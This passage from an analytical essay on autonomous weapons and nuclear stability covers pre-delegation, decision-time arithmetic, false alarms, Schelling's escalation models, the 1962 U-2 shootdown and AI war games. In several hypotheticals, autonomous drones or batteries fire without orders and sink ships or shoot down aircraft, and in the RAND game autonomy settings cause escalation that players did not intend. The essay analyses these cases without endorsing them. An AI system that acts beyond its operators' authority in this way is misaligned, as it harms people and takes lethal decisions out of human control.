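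Mazarr's other objection, which applies fully here, is that MAIM copies the name of mutual assured destruction but reverses its logic, because the Cold War balance rested on second-strike capability and not on threats to strike first. Mazarr therefore proposes hiding, dispersing, hardening and duplicating the parts of an AI programme to make it hard to attack, and promising not to strike the other side's. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience ahead of slowing down a rival.

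### Designs that invite a strike and designs that defeat one

The two features of an autonomous force that matter most to a rival considering an early strike are whether a single attack can reach most of the force and what its weapons do when they lose contact.

| | Weapons go home when cut off | Weapons carry on when cut off |
|---|---|---|
| One base, one command post, shared software | Most attractive. A raid or a jammer could end the danger quickly | Attractive while the weapons are parked, dangerous once they are in the air |
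| Many bases, separate commands, different software | Raids are mostly futile, but jamming may ground part of the force for a while | Futile, and may cause the attack that the rival fears |

Variety in the weapons themselves also makes a force harder to disable. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Los Alamos researchers Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) doubt that the United States can protect its present deterrent against every weakness that AI might find, partly because new submarines take about a decade to build. They think that preparing many different means of attack is safer than reinforcing the old ones, though they concede that doing so could start an arms race.

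Future AI might make even a dispersed force easier to disable. The Modern War Institute at West Point considers it possible that superintelligence would produce a weapon that could shut down an enemy's command systems. But Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligent attacker. They add that fear of a disabling strike may make a state quick to use force, even if the fear is unjustified.

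A threatener that wants to discourage an early strike could scatter its drones and have them go home if they lose contact. It would keep most of the protection against a raid that it would get by letting them fight on alone, and it could ground them once the rival complied. Drones that fight on alone are hard to recall, and a rival that concedes needs to know that the danger will end. The rival would also have less to fear from drones that go home, since it could jam the nearest ones without much risk of setting them off.

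## How a rival's pre-delegation shortens the time for decisions

A rival that cannot disable the drones can still make sure it can hit back by deciding in advance when its missile crews, ship captains and air defence computers may fire without approval from the capital. This pre-delegation takes few resources, can be done in secret, and works whether or not anyone can find the drones. But it hands decisions to people and machines with less information than the leaders have, and it leaves leaders on both sides less time to decide.

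### What remains of thirty minutes

Decision time is the result of a subtraction:

decision time = time until impact − detection − assessment − communication − execution

Detection ends when a sensor picks up the attack, and assessment ends when officers have judged whether it is real. Communication covers reaching the leaders and sending their order. Execution is the time the forces need to act on that order.

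In a Russian nuclear attack on the United States, missiles from Russian territory would arrive in about 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines near the American coast in perhaps half that, according to the Congressional Research Service. Satellites would detect the launch within minutes of liftoff, as Cortino and Murphy (2026) explain in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*. In *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, the former missile launch officer Bruce Blair (2018) allowed a couple of minutes for sending the order to retaliate and estimated that land-based missiles could leave their silos within five minutes of the president's decision. For an attack from Russian territory, that leaves about 25 minutes for everything else, the same figure that Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues (2023) give in *Prove It Before You Use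 It*.

Most of the 25 minutes would be spent checking the warning and getting the president and the advisers onto a secure line. Estimates of the time left for a decision vary. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who say under 10 minutes. Blair wrote that a commander might brief the president in as little as 30 seconds and that the president might then have six minutes or less. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, allows two or three minutes at best. By these estimates, roughly 15 to 23 of the 25 minutes would pass before the president starts to weigh the options.

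If a nearby submarine fired the missile, officers would have only 10 minutes left after setting aside the five needed to launch. The preliminary steps alone would take longer than that, so they would have to skip some checks or accept that the missiles in the silos might not launch in time.

Newer weapons shorten the time for decisions by delaying detection. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) discusses boost-glide missiles, some of which carry conventional warheads. They fly no faster than older long-range missiles, but they steer around sensors, so the defender sees them late and has only single-digit minutes to respond. Suppose the defender has nine minutes, the upper end of that range. If it needs five to launch its own threatened missiles, four are left for assessment, communication and judgment. If assessment and communication take three, the leader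 has one minute to decide.

Ordinary fighting can be faster still. The same article mentions a military analysis that called the 2026 war with Iran a "90-second war", in which Iranian crews tried to fire hidden missiles and drones before American drones found them. If a crew has 90 seconds and spends 20 noticing the drone overhead, 30 identifying it, 15 reporting it and 15 firing, it has ten seconds left for judgment. A cabinet can't make a decision in ten seconds, so a government that wants a say must have it beforehand, when it writes the rules for firing.

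The subtraction matters only for things the attack can destroy. An American submarine needs about 15 minutes to launch after the president gives the order, much longer than a silo does, but Blair pointed out that it can wait at sea for months. In a study for Congress, *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) found that the pressure to fire quickly would apply mostly to missiles in silos, which cannot be moved. A president might also feel it if the command system looked fragile or if he or she did not expect to survive. Chambers and colleagues thought an all-out attack of this kind very unlikely, and preferred to protect forces and communications better rather than give up the option of a quick launch.

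### Why a nervous rival would hand over authority

Before an ordered attack there are often signs, such as bombers moving or leave being cancelled, that give the other side's leaders time to get to a bunker and stay near a telephone. An unordered attack may come without such warning, while the prime minister is on a plane. Even in the American system, which exists for such moments, Blair reported that alerts during exercises and real missile incidents often failed to reach key advisers in time, and that sometimes none of them joined the call. A government that worries about a rival's drone fleet firing without orders may well conclude that somebody on the spot needs the authority to respond.

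Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that governments may fear losing a machine-speed conventional war before they can make a reasoned decision about their nuclear weapons. That fear gives them another reason to pre-delegate or to adopt launch on warning, which means firing their missiles after sensors report an attack but before the first warhead lands.

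Pre-delegation saves the minutes that a rival's commander would have spent contacting the capital and waiting for an answer, so the rival's forces respond sooner. But the rival's leaders may not take part in the decision at all. The threatener's leaders also have less time to decide, because they no longer have the minutes the rival's leaders would have spent deliberating.

Suppose a patrol drone sinks the rival's coastguard ship at noon. If the rival's cabinet needs 40 minutes to meet and order a missile strike, and the missiles take five minutes to arrive, the threatener has until 12:45 to find out what its drone did, recall the others and call the rival to explain. If instead the nearest captain has standing authority to fire on the drone base and takes five minutes to use it, the missiles land at 12:10. If news of the sinking takes 15 minutes to reach the threatener's government, the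 missiles hit the base before that government knows about the sinking. The threatener will expect this, which gives it a reason to loosen its own commanders' instructions.

### What Cold War governments delegated

The United States delegated authority to use nuclear weapons in advance for decades. A 1956 policy paper, reproduced by Wellerstein (2020) in *NSC 5602/1, "Basic National Security Policy"*, left it to the president to decide what authority to give. By then, Eisenhower had begun with air defence. According to the National Security Archive, a Washington research group that gets government papers declassified, he approved instructions in the mid-1950s for using nuclear weapons to defend American territory against air attack, and soon came to support broader ones. These covered other nuclear attacks that left no time or means to consult higher authority, such as a sudden Soviet attack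 on major American forces in Europe, or missiles heading for the United States when nobody could reach the president.

In late 1959, Eisenhower approved instructions that gave some commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons, as the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) disclosed. These commanders included the heads of the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic.

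The surviving text of the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, from the Joint Chiefs of Staff to the Strategic Air Command, covers a case in which a nuclear attack on the United States has occurred, approved procedures have authenticated it, and the commander cannot communicate with the Joint Chiefs. Censors have removed what follows, presumably the part about what the commander could then do. The parallel *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* required the commander to tell crewed retaliatory forces that headquarters might recall them before they reached their targets. Leaders therefore had some time to reconsider after launching aircraft, but not after launching missiles. In one Eisenhower-era study in the National Security Archive (2019) collection on launch on warning, planners doubted that the United States would ever fire missiles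 on warning alone.

The presidents accepted almost automatic nuclear use against incoming bombers, but the National Security Archive finds that they tried to prevent impulsive use in other circumstances. According to Blair, every president from Eisenhower to Reagan pre-delegated extensively, and the practice shrank at the end of the Cold War because it could compromise civilian control.

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, the partly automatic system that was supposed to work after the leaders were dead. Horowitz describes the sequence that most accounts give:

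1. The system detects a nuclear attack.
2. It notifies the General Staff in Moscow and looks for a response.
3. If none comes, it transfers launch authority to local commanders.
4. It fires communication rockets, which send those commanders the order to launch at the United States.

Historians disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviets ever fully deployed it. In one account, machinery determines when to launch and people carry out the launch. Cortino and Murphy describe an American system for a similar emergency, the Emergency Rocket Communications System, which was developed in 1961 to broadcast launch codes by rocket if leaders could not transmit their orders. Horowitz adds that the American system also relayed a launch order automatically, but only after a human had activated it.

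### The case for a guaranteed reply

There is a serious argument that arrangements like Perimeter make war less likely. A leader who gets a doubtful warning can launch or wait, and the warning can be real or false. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) lays out the four combinations. Waiting through a false alarm is only a close call, while launching on one starts a nuclear war. Waiting through a real attack is frightening mainly because the attack might destroy the means of reply, so if retaliation will happen anyway, the leader has less reason to launch before the warning is confirmed.

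Suppose leaders think a warning is 60 per cent likely to be real, and they assign a loss of 100 both to launching by mistake and to being disarmed while they wait. Launching then has an expected loss of 40 and waiting one of 60, so they launch. If a backup system cuts the loss from waiting through a real attack to 20, the expected loss from waiting falls to 12, so they wait. An enemy also has less to gain from killing the leaders, since their deaths would not prevent retaliation.

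The American record gives this argument some support. The National Security Archive reports that presidents approved pre-delegation partly to reduce the danger of a catastrophic nuclear exchange. Falcone and colleagues propose a modern version, which they credit to the retired admiral James Winnefeld and call "decide-under-attack". After a warning, the president could order a delayed strike. If the warning turned out to be false, the president would cancel the strike. If the president died or communications failed, the forces would carry it out. This is pre-delegation with a delay, meant to give leaders more time.

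Falcone and colleagues concede that an attacker might plant a convincing false warning in several systems, wait for the delayed order, and then cut communications so that no cancellation gets through. They think the delay and the spare channels would make this hard. Still, a rival that jams a drone faces the same problem, because the jamming also blocks the order to return.

Deterrence also requires the enemy to know about the arrangement. The American instructions were among the best-kept secrets of the Cold War, so they can hardly have discouraged a Soviet strike on Washington except by making Soviet planners guess. Reagan's government did value that uncertainty. Under a directive in the National Security Archive's 2019 collection, the United States was not to rely irrevocably on launch on warning, but was to leave Soviet planners with "strong uncertainty as to how we might actually respond."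 This is close to a manufactured risk, although the uncertainty was about what leaders would choose rather than what a machine might do.

### False alarms and the people who catch them

A guaranteed reply is safe only if its test for whether an attack has happened is reliable. On 9 November 1979 the North American air defence command, NORAD, received a false warning of an attack. That autumn William Odom, on the White House national security staff, had argued that warning systems were "just not good enough" to justify a quick launch. He had recommended dropping the option from the war plan, but his superiors kept it.

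In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system Oko showed American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, correctly reported a malfunction instead of an attack. Horowitz calls this the most prominent public example of a machine error that nearly caused a nuclear war. Petrov kept a false report from reaching his superiors, who would still have had to decide how to respond. Pre-delegation removes those later checks, and full automation also removes the watch officer's judgment.

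Pre-delegation also multiplies the number of people who have to recognize a false alarm. A single headquarters that recognizes 99 per cent of false alarms gets one in a hundred wrong. If ten commanders are each as reliable and judge independently, at least one of them will be wrong about nearly one false alarm in ten.

As a further safeguard, Perimeter required a loss of contact with the General Staff. Suppose that in a crisis there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false detection and a one-in-a-hundred chance that the General Staff doesn't answer. If the two are independent, both happen in one of every 100,000 crises. But an opponent that jams command links, perhaps only to stop some drones, might raise the chance of silence to one in two. The combined risk is then one in 2,000, fifty times higher, and the opponent may not know it has raised it.

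AI could help detect an attack. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force to weed out false missile tracks by an object's speed, shape and altitude. AI might also spot a faulty sensor. Horowitz points out that recognizing a launch sooner would give leaders back some of their time to decide. But nobody has a large set of real nuclear attacks to train on, so developers have to simulate them. And as Agahi notes, a system may detect a missile correctly without taking into account whether the political situation makes an attack likely or absurd.

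The larger worry is that the next officer in Petrov's position may show *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine more than it deserves. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka and two colleagues in which people monitored a system with or without an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People with the aid did worse than those without it. They missed events that the aid didn't flag, and followed its advice even when their training and other, fully reliable indicators contradicted it. Falcone and colleagues expect this bias to be severe in missile warning. Because attacks almost never happen, the system will be right day after day when it reports "no attack", and its operators will think it more accurate than it is.

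Hacking makes matters worse, because an intruder could hide real missiles or invent false ones. Falcone and colleagues expect a nuclear equal to hide missiles so as to shorten the victim's decision time before a first strike. They expect terrorists or a weaker state to invent missiles in the hope of starting a war between others. A government that fears hidden missiles will want its forces to react to fainter signals, which makes invented missiles more dangerous.

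### Confidence in the second strike

Horowitz argues that whether AI makes this more likely depends on how sure a state is that it could retaliate after a first strike. A confident state has little to gain from a fast but unreliable system, but one that expects to lose its weapons or leaders in the first minutes of an attack may accept a higher risk of accidents in exchange for speed.

Horowitz thinks this would fit some of what governments have done. Senior American officials have sounded unenthusiastic about AI in the core of the nuclear system, and the air force general in charge of the bombers said in 2016 that the B-21 would have a crew. Russia, which is weaker in conventional forces, has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons such as Poseidon, a long-range torpedo whose progress is uncertain. North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might be tempted too. Political systems may also matter,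 since an autocrat who distrusts the army may prefer machines that can't refuse an order. Horowitz calls the evidence nascent, and with only a handful of countries that differ in so many ways, it isn't possible to separate the effect of confidence from other causes.

If the argument is right, a threatener should worry about more than misfires, because underwater drones that shadow a rival's missile submarines may push the rival towards automation without ever firing a shot. Horowitz doubts that such tracking will work well, because the sea hampers communication and small vehicles lack power, but the rival's response depends on whether it believes the tracking works. The risk is probably greatest while a technology is new and people expect too much of it. Horowitz also describes a later period when people trust the technology too little, and an early-warning officer might ignore a good program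 that has correctly identified a false alarm.

*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* takes a more relaxed view, arguing that no leader, least of all an autocrat, would give up the most important decision of a lifetime. In China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a nuclear launch, and among more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none concerned nuclear decisions. This is a good reason to doubt that governments will let a computer launch nuclear weapons, but a much weaker reason to doubt that they will pre-delegate to officers, because American presidents did so for some thirty years. The argument also doesn't cover the ten-second decisions, which involve conventional weapons.

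### Schelling's nervous players

Each side's precautions can make the other more dangerous. Schelling illustrates this with the householder and the burglar, who may shoot out of nervousness instead of calculation. Each man's nervousness depends on how likely he thinks the other is to shoot. When one sees the other's hand shake, he becomes more likely to fire by accident, which frightens the other further. Schelling's threshold game, earlier in the same chapter, could not show this build-up of fear because its players either have a reason to attack or don't.

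Schelling found that a government relying on a warning system can behave like a frightened man. Its radar operators may mistake an attacking plane for a seagull and do nothing, or make the opposite mistake and set off a war. Schelling called the chance of recognizing a real attack *R* and the chance of attacking because of a false alarm *B*. With a given budget, each side can raise *R* only by also raising *B*, and it chooses the combination based on how much it fears each error.

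Suppose there are three settings. The strict one recognizes 80 per cent of real attacks and has a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a mistaken one. The middle one recognizes 95 per cent, with a 2 per cent chance of a mistake, and the loose one 99 per cent, with a 6 per cent chance. Using the payoffs from Schelling's earlier game, and assuming that the other side always sees a mistaken attack coming, the strict setting is best until the chance of being attacked reaches about 17 per cent. The middle one is best from there to about 67 per cent, and the loose one above that. A government whose fear of attack rises from 10 to 20 per cent should therefore switch from the strict setting to the middle one, which quadruples its chance of attacking by mistake. The risk rises because its officers now wait for less evidence, much as they do under pre-delegation, and not because the government has become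 more aggressive.

The other side, seeing a more dangerous opponent, may do the same. Schelling described the result as a "multiplier" system that is either stable or explosive. A simple version of it has each side's risk of attacking equal to a base *a* plus *b* times the other's risk. The base contains everything that doesn't depend on fear, including faulty drones, and *b* measures how strongly each side reacts. If both sides are alike, both settle at

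*a* / (1 − *b*).

If *a* is 0.02 and *b* is 0.5, the risk rises from 0.02 to 0.03, then to 0.035, and eventually levels off at 0.04. If *b* is 0.8, the risk levels off at 0.10, even though the machines are just as reliable. If *b* is 1 or more, the risk never levels off.

Now let the threatener manufacture some risk by raising its own base from 0.02 to 0.04:

| Strength of reaction (*b*) | Each side's risk before | Threatener's risk after | Rival's risk after |
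|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| 0.8 | 10% | 15.6% | 14.4% |

The threatener intends to add two percentage points of danger. When reactions are strong, the danger from its own forces rises by more than five points, and the danger from the rival's forces, which now threaten the threatener, rises by more than four.

One side can stop the spiral by reacting weakly, even if the other reacts strongly. In Schelling's model the equilibrium is stable if the two sides' reaction strengths, *b*, multiply to less than 1. If the rival has pre-delegated so freely that its *b* is 1.2, and the threatener's is 0.5, the product is 0.6 and the risks settle at 7.5 per cent for the threatener and 11 per cent for the rival. If the threatener's *b* is 0.9 instead, the product is 1.08 and the risks don't settle. This is a reason to keep slow, dull procedures even when the other side has abandoned them.

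Nobody has measured *b* for any pair of countries, and real reactions may not be linear. Fear may also make a country more cautious. Schelling noticed that an opponent with more sensitive warning is harder to surprise, so attacking it by mistake would have worse consequences. That can be a reason to tighten one's own criteria for attacking.

He also saw why the two sides would find it hard to stop. Both would be better off if they both used stricter settings, but each prefers a loose setting whatever the other does, as in the prisoner's dilemma. In his basic case, two sides that were equally likely to attack deliberately and had to have identical systems would do best with no warning systems. An agreement on settings would be almost impossible to check, because the settings are largely instructions about how sure an officer must be before acting. Standing orders to a submarine captain are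 just as hard for a rival to observe.

Schelling therefore returned to changing what each side can do, either by making forces less able to attack by surprise or by paying for warning systems that reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. But an improved sensor may leave both sides with more false alarms than before if it makes it harder to reduce them without missing real attacks.

### What governments have promised

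Several nuclear powers have promised to keep people in charge of launch decisions. The 2022 American Nuclear Posture Review committed to keeping a person involved in every step critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use. Britain, France and the United States submitted a joint paper on responsible nuclear practice that year, and Horowitz counts all three, with China, as having ruled out AI in key nuclear decisions. China's commitment rests on the agreement about human control that Xi and Biden reached in November 2024. The US defence act for 2025 also calls for human control. In February 2026 a senior American defence official told *The Washington Post* that the Pentagon was not considering letting AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to the encyclopedia article *Nuclear command and control*.

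The four countries Horowitz names do not include Russia, India, Pakistan, North Korea or Israel. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) proposed extending the agreement between Xi and Biden to all nuclear-armed states, or having each leader make the promise separately. Horowitz expects the states least sure of their second strike to be least willing to make it, because an automatic trigger is most useful to them.

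The agreement between Xi and Biden covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the American review also covers the steps that inform the president. Neither rules out AI in detection and assessment, where it could mislead the human who decides. Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists, quoted in Futurism, could find no standing Pentagon guidance on whether or how AI should enter nuclear command systems. The Irregular Warfare Center complains that Beijing is building military AI while declining to define its limits. None of the pledges guarantees the human any particular amount of time to decide.

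Promises like Xi and Biden's to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons also allow pre-delegation to people. In most accounts of Perimeter, local commanders launched the missiles, so the Soviet Union could have claimed to be keeping such a promise while the system was running. Eisenhower's instructions would also have been allowed. The promise wouldn't stop a patrol drone from sinking a ship without orders, because the drone carries no nuclear weapon, and it wouldn't stop a captain from having permission to respond to the drone within five minutes.

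## What people and AI models have done in real and simulated crises

### Three preemptive wars since 1815

In Schelling's game, two governments that both prefer peace can still attack each other out of fear, but real governments have seldom done so. In "Exploding the Powder Keg Myth" (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter looked for wars that began this way. According to RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, he found only three since 1815: the First World War, China's attack on United Nations forces during the Korean War, and the Arab-Israeli war of 1967.

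RAND uses "preemptive" only for wars in which the attacker believes an enemy attack is imminent, which excludes preventive wars and wars of conquest.

Scholars dispute even this short list. In July 1914 Germany faced a war with France and Russia at once, and its generals thought they could win only by defeating France before Russia was ready to fight, which gave them a strong reason to move first. But they also had a preventive motive, because they expected Russia to grow stronger every year as it industrialized and improved its railways. The political scientist Scott Sagan thought the war had more to do with great powers keeping promises to their allies. The 1967 war is the standard example of preemption, and according to an essay from the Carnegie Council, which studies ethics in international affairs, it is the only one that was clearly justified.

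Reiter argues that preemptive wars are rare because leaders recognize when both sides in a crisis are tempted to shoot first, and they use diplomacy to avoid a war they would rather not fight. RAND adds that leaders who are planning an attack usually hide it, so their victims seldom get the chance to preempt.

Neither explanation applies easily to autonomous forces. Diplomacy does little to reduce the risk that a machine will misfire. And a state that deliberately creates such a risk can only frighten its rival by letting the rival know about it, which gives the rival a warning that most victims of surprise attacks never had.

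Another reason for restraint, the political damage from striking first, does apply to autonomous forces. In October 1973, Israel decided not to strike Egypt first because it expected the political damage to outweigh the considerable military advantages. Egypt and Syria then attacked. RAND finds that the damage is greatest when the threat doesn't look dire and imminent to outsiders. A rival that bombed a drone base because of a 5 per cent chance of a malfunction would have great trouble persuading its allies that it acted in self-defence.

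Stephen Van Evera, another political scientist, objects that there have been more preemptive wars than Reiter allows, and that the few Reiter lists were devastating and could happen again. A government also can't use the count alone to estimate how likely preemption is in its own crisis, because the estimate depends on how many crises put leaders under real pressure to strike first. The rate would be one in ten if there were 30 such crises and one in a hundred if there were 300.

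### Striking early is more common than striking at the last moment

Preventive wars seem to be much more frequent. Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, used databases of the 79 major interstate wars between 1816 and 1997. Lindley counted a war as preemptive or preventive when a state that was content with the existing order attacked one that wanted to change it. The best estimate was that 29 per cent of the wars met this definition, with a range of 19 to 33 per cent depending on the coding rules.

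The databases don't record how soon the attackers expected to be attacked, so Lindley could not separate preemption from prevention. But 29 per cent of 79 wars is about 23, and if Reiter is right that only three wars were preemptive, about 20 of those 23 were preventive. (The comparison is rough because the two scholars used different methods, and Lindley's definition of a preventive war includes fighting to stop a rival from becoming more powerful.) A threatener should therefore worry about the years before its autonomous forces are ready at least as much as about the hours after they deploy.

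Lindley also found that the states that started these wars had, taken together, less than half the power of the states they attacked, while states that attacked to overturn the existing order had at least twice the power of their victims. Lindley reads the difference as a sign that the weaker attackers were desperate. If that is right, being much stronger than a rival doesn't protect a threatening state from an early strike.

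The databases include only wars with more than a thousand battle casualties, so a raid on a drone base would probably not appear in such a count. Israel's 1981 air strike on Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear facility, destroyed its target without starting a war of that size. RAND's case studies include smaller attacks, along with some that governments considered and rejected. Eight of them involve one state's plans against another between 1945 and 1983. In four cases the state attacked, against Egypt in 1956, Egypt and Syria in 1967, Iraq in 1981 and Grenada in 1983. None of these targets had nuclear weapons. In the other four, Israel held back in 1973, and the United States considered attacking the Soviet Union, China's nuclear programme and the Soviet missiles in Cuba but did not.

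Eight selected cases can't establish a rule, and more than fear of retaliation held the Americans back. RAND reports that moral revulsion was a leading reason Truman's and Eisenhower's governments rejected a preventive war against the Soviet Union. Still, the pattern fits the calculations in earlier sections, which suggest that a government is much more likely to attack an isolated target whose owner can do little in return.

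### When there is less time to talk

Reiter's explanation depends on leaders having time for diplomacy. In 1914 a month passed between the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand and the first declaration of war, and diplomacy still failed. If missile crews and drones fight each other within 90 seconds, no diplomat can step in before the first clash is over. Governments could still negotiate afterwards about whether to keep fighting, so speed limits their ability to prevent a clash more than their ability to contain one.

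Nuclear weapons may make leaders more careful. In the 1950s the strategist Albert Wohlstetter warned that American bombers stationed close to the Soviet Union could be an irresistible target in a crisis, much like drones at a forward base. The Soviets never attacked them, and RAND concludes that both superpowers were hugely reluctant to risk even a major conventional war with each other. But in *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London points out that the world has only about 80 years of experience with nuclear weapons, and that historians can study only crises that ended without nuclear use. Some of this apparent caution may therefore have been luck.

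The events of 1914 also show that a mistaken belief about weapons can be enough to make striking first attractive. Almost all European armies believed that attackers had the advantage, despite the evidence of the American Civil War and the Boer War, and they misjudged the effects of machine guns and barbed wire. Today a government could make the same kind of mistake if its officers wrongly expected a cyberattack to ground every enemy drone.

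### The U-2 over Cuba

The closest precedent for an attack by forces that leaders don't fully control came on 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. The United States had discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and was photographing them from U-2 spy planes. Moscow had not approved firing on these planes. That morning, Major Rudolf Anderson's U-2 had been over the island for about an hour when the Soviet generals on duty tried to reach their commander, General Issa Pliyev, and could not. They feared that Anderson's photographs would guide an American air raid, so they ordered the attack themselves. An anti-aircraft missile brought down the plane and killed Anderson.

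Four days before the Soviets shot down a U-2 over Cuba during the 1962 missile crisis, Kennedy and his advisers had agreed that if this happened, American aircraft would destroy the missile site responsible. When it did happen, the Americans didn't know who had given the order, and some of the advisers took the attack for a deliberate escalation by Moscow.

Kennedy held back the raid to see whether the Soviets would fire on the next day's flights. That evening his brother Robert met the Soviet ambassador to press for a settlement, and the next day Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. Moscow rebuked its generals in Cuba for acting hastily.

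The raid would have hit forces that had just escalated without orders and might do so again. Kennedy had the aircraft, a plan that called for the raid, and a pilot's death as justification. According to RAND, his administration also expected to do badly in the coming midterm elections if it looked too soft on the Soviets, but he still waited. The pilot's death was a small loss compared with what a war would bring, and Kennedy had a way to reach Khrushchev and good reason to think that Khrushchev also wanted to avoid war.

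If an autonomous battery in Cuba, rather than the generals, had classed the U-2 as hostile and shot it down, Anderson would still have died and Kennedy would still have decided whether to order the raid. Kennedy might even have found it easier to hold back if he had known that a machine had fired, because nobody in Moscow would have chosen to kill an American.

The difference would have been greater on later flights. Khrushchev could tell his generals to stop, and they could understand why. He could have switched off an autonomous battery only if his orders reached it, and American jamming before a raid might have blocked them. If a battery had a one-in-ten chance of firing at each passing plane, then over ten flights it would have about a 65 per cent chance of firing at least once and about a 26 per cent chance of firing at least twice. Kennedy was prepared to overlook one attack for a day,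 but a second would have been much harder to excuse, whatever its cause.

Automation on the American side would have been more dangerous. The agreed plan was a simple rule to attack any site that shot down a U-2, but the attack still needed Kennedy's order, so he could change his mind. If he had given the rule to a computer, or delegated the raid in advance to an air force general, the bombs might have fallen that afternoon. They would probably have killed Soviet soldiers, and the Soviet forces in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons that the Americans didn't know about.

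This is a single case, and both leaders were badly frightened by then. It supports Pauly and McDermott's view that an unordered attack usually leaves leaders with a choice, but having that choice can take a lot of luck. Here, the generals fired at a plane that was taking photographs. If they had fired a nuclear weapon, Kennedy would have had much less reason to wait until morning.

### Experienced players and a rival with unknown AI

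No country has yet had a comparable crisis over autonomous forces, so researchers have used simulations. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two tabletop exercises from early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience. The players represented Green State, a nuclear power whose small ally, Orange State, had a dispute at sea with another nuclear power, Purple State. Both nuclear powers had second-strike capability.

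The researchers randomly assigned players to two groups, whose briefings differed only in one intelligence estimate. One group learned how far Purple had built AI into its military and government, which was about as far as Green had. The other group knew that Purple used AI, but not how much or for what. The researchers also fixed Purple's moves in advance, so Purple escalated whatever the players did.

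In the first round, before any fighting, each player chose three responses from 24 options ranging from diplomacy to military moves. The two groups did not differ significantly in the kinds of response they chose or in the average severity of those responses. More than 60 per cent of players in each group combined several kinds of pressure. CSIS concluded that a rival's level of AI had no observable effect on strategy.

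That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. Both groups faced a rival with AI, and the only difference was whether they knew how much it had, so the games tested the effect of that knowledge rather than the effect of the AI itself. The groups were also small, with about 15 people in each. Even if the true rates of making some choice were 30 per cent in one group and 60 per cent in the other, a standard statistical test would miss the difference more than half the time.

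There were hints of a difference even in the first round. Players who knew Purple's capabilities chose the mildest signals ten times, compared with four times in the other group, because they expected Purple's systems to notice even weak signals. Players who didn't know chose moves of medium severity 60 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent in the informed group, because they wanted to probe what Purple could do. They also put more effort into diplomacy, hoping to find out how Purple used its AI.

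By the third round, Purple had attacked Green's early-warning radars, intelligence satellites and bomber bases, and was threatening to use nuclear weapons. The players who didn't know about Purple's AI now chose significantly harder conventional strikes. They argued that a decisive blow might end the fighting, and they meant it to compensate for what they didn't know. The players who knew chose limited strikes that left Purple a way out. Yet the two groups' ratings of the danger of nuclear escalation, on a six-point scale, did not differ significantly.

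If this result holds up, a threatening state that leaves its rival unsure about its machines may face harder attacks once fighting starts. In Abbink and colleagues' laboratory game, by contrast, players struck much less often when they couldn't see how well armed their opponent was. The two findings may be compatible, because a state that doesn't know whether a strike will succeed has a reason to hold back, but can't do so as easily once it is at war. There is also a fair chance that the CSIS result is a fluke. The researchers reported six comparisons between the groups, and if AI knowledge had no effect on any of them, chance would still produce at least one statistically significant difference about a quarter of the time.

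From the second round on, players chose which part of Purple's military network to attack: its sensors, communications, data processing, decision-making or weapons. The groups' choices did not differ significantly, but their reasons did. Players who understood Purple's AI talked about disrupting its decision systems, for example by feeding them false data, to slow the crisis and weaken Purple's ability to retaliate at machine speed. They were wary of bombing data centres, which often share sites with civilian power and telecommunications. The other group preferred to destroy weapons because it couldn't tell what an attack on the software would achieve. Some players also worried that cutting communications would leave Purple's algorithms with outdated information and worsen their advice.

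Of the simulations described here, this one comes closest to letting players strike a rival's machines. But the players chose targets only after Purple had bombed Green's ally and killed four Green advisers, so their strikes were retaliation. Purple's AI mostly helped people make decisions, and the scenario gave players no particular reason to fear that it would attack without orders. A test of preemption would have to offer the strike earlier, while the rival's autonomous forces were dangerous but had not yet fired. It would also need a second group facing the same forces under human control, and both groups would need the option to concede or wait.

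### Turning up the autonomy to show resolve

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes an earlier war game in which players had to think about a rival's AI, as in the CSIS game, and also decide how much freedom to give their own machines. The study was exploratory and covered conventional crises in which both people and machines make decisions. During the conflict, players put their systems on different autonomous settings to signal resolve and commitment.

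A player who lets a system act more freely is telling the opponent that the next step may no longer depend on a human order, which is very close to deliberately creating a risk. The players apparently saw this as a natural way to bargain, much as a government might put its bombers on alert.

The tactic also proved dangerous in the game, because the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. RAND expected machines to be worse than people at interpreting the signals deterrence depends on, especially signals that an opponent wants to de-escalate. For example, a human captain may hold fire after seeing an enemy ship turn away, but a machine may not classify the turn as a signal unless its designers anticipated it.

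RAND also inferred from the game that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. Sterbenz and Trager reached a similar view through theory, arguing that a state shows more commitment when it risks lives. A player who raises the autonomy setting gives up some control without putting anyone in the front line, so the move may be both a dangerous signal and a weak one.

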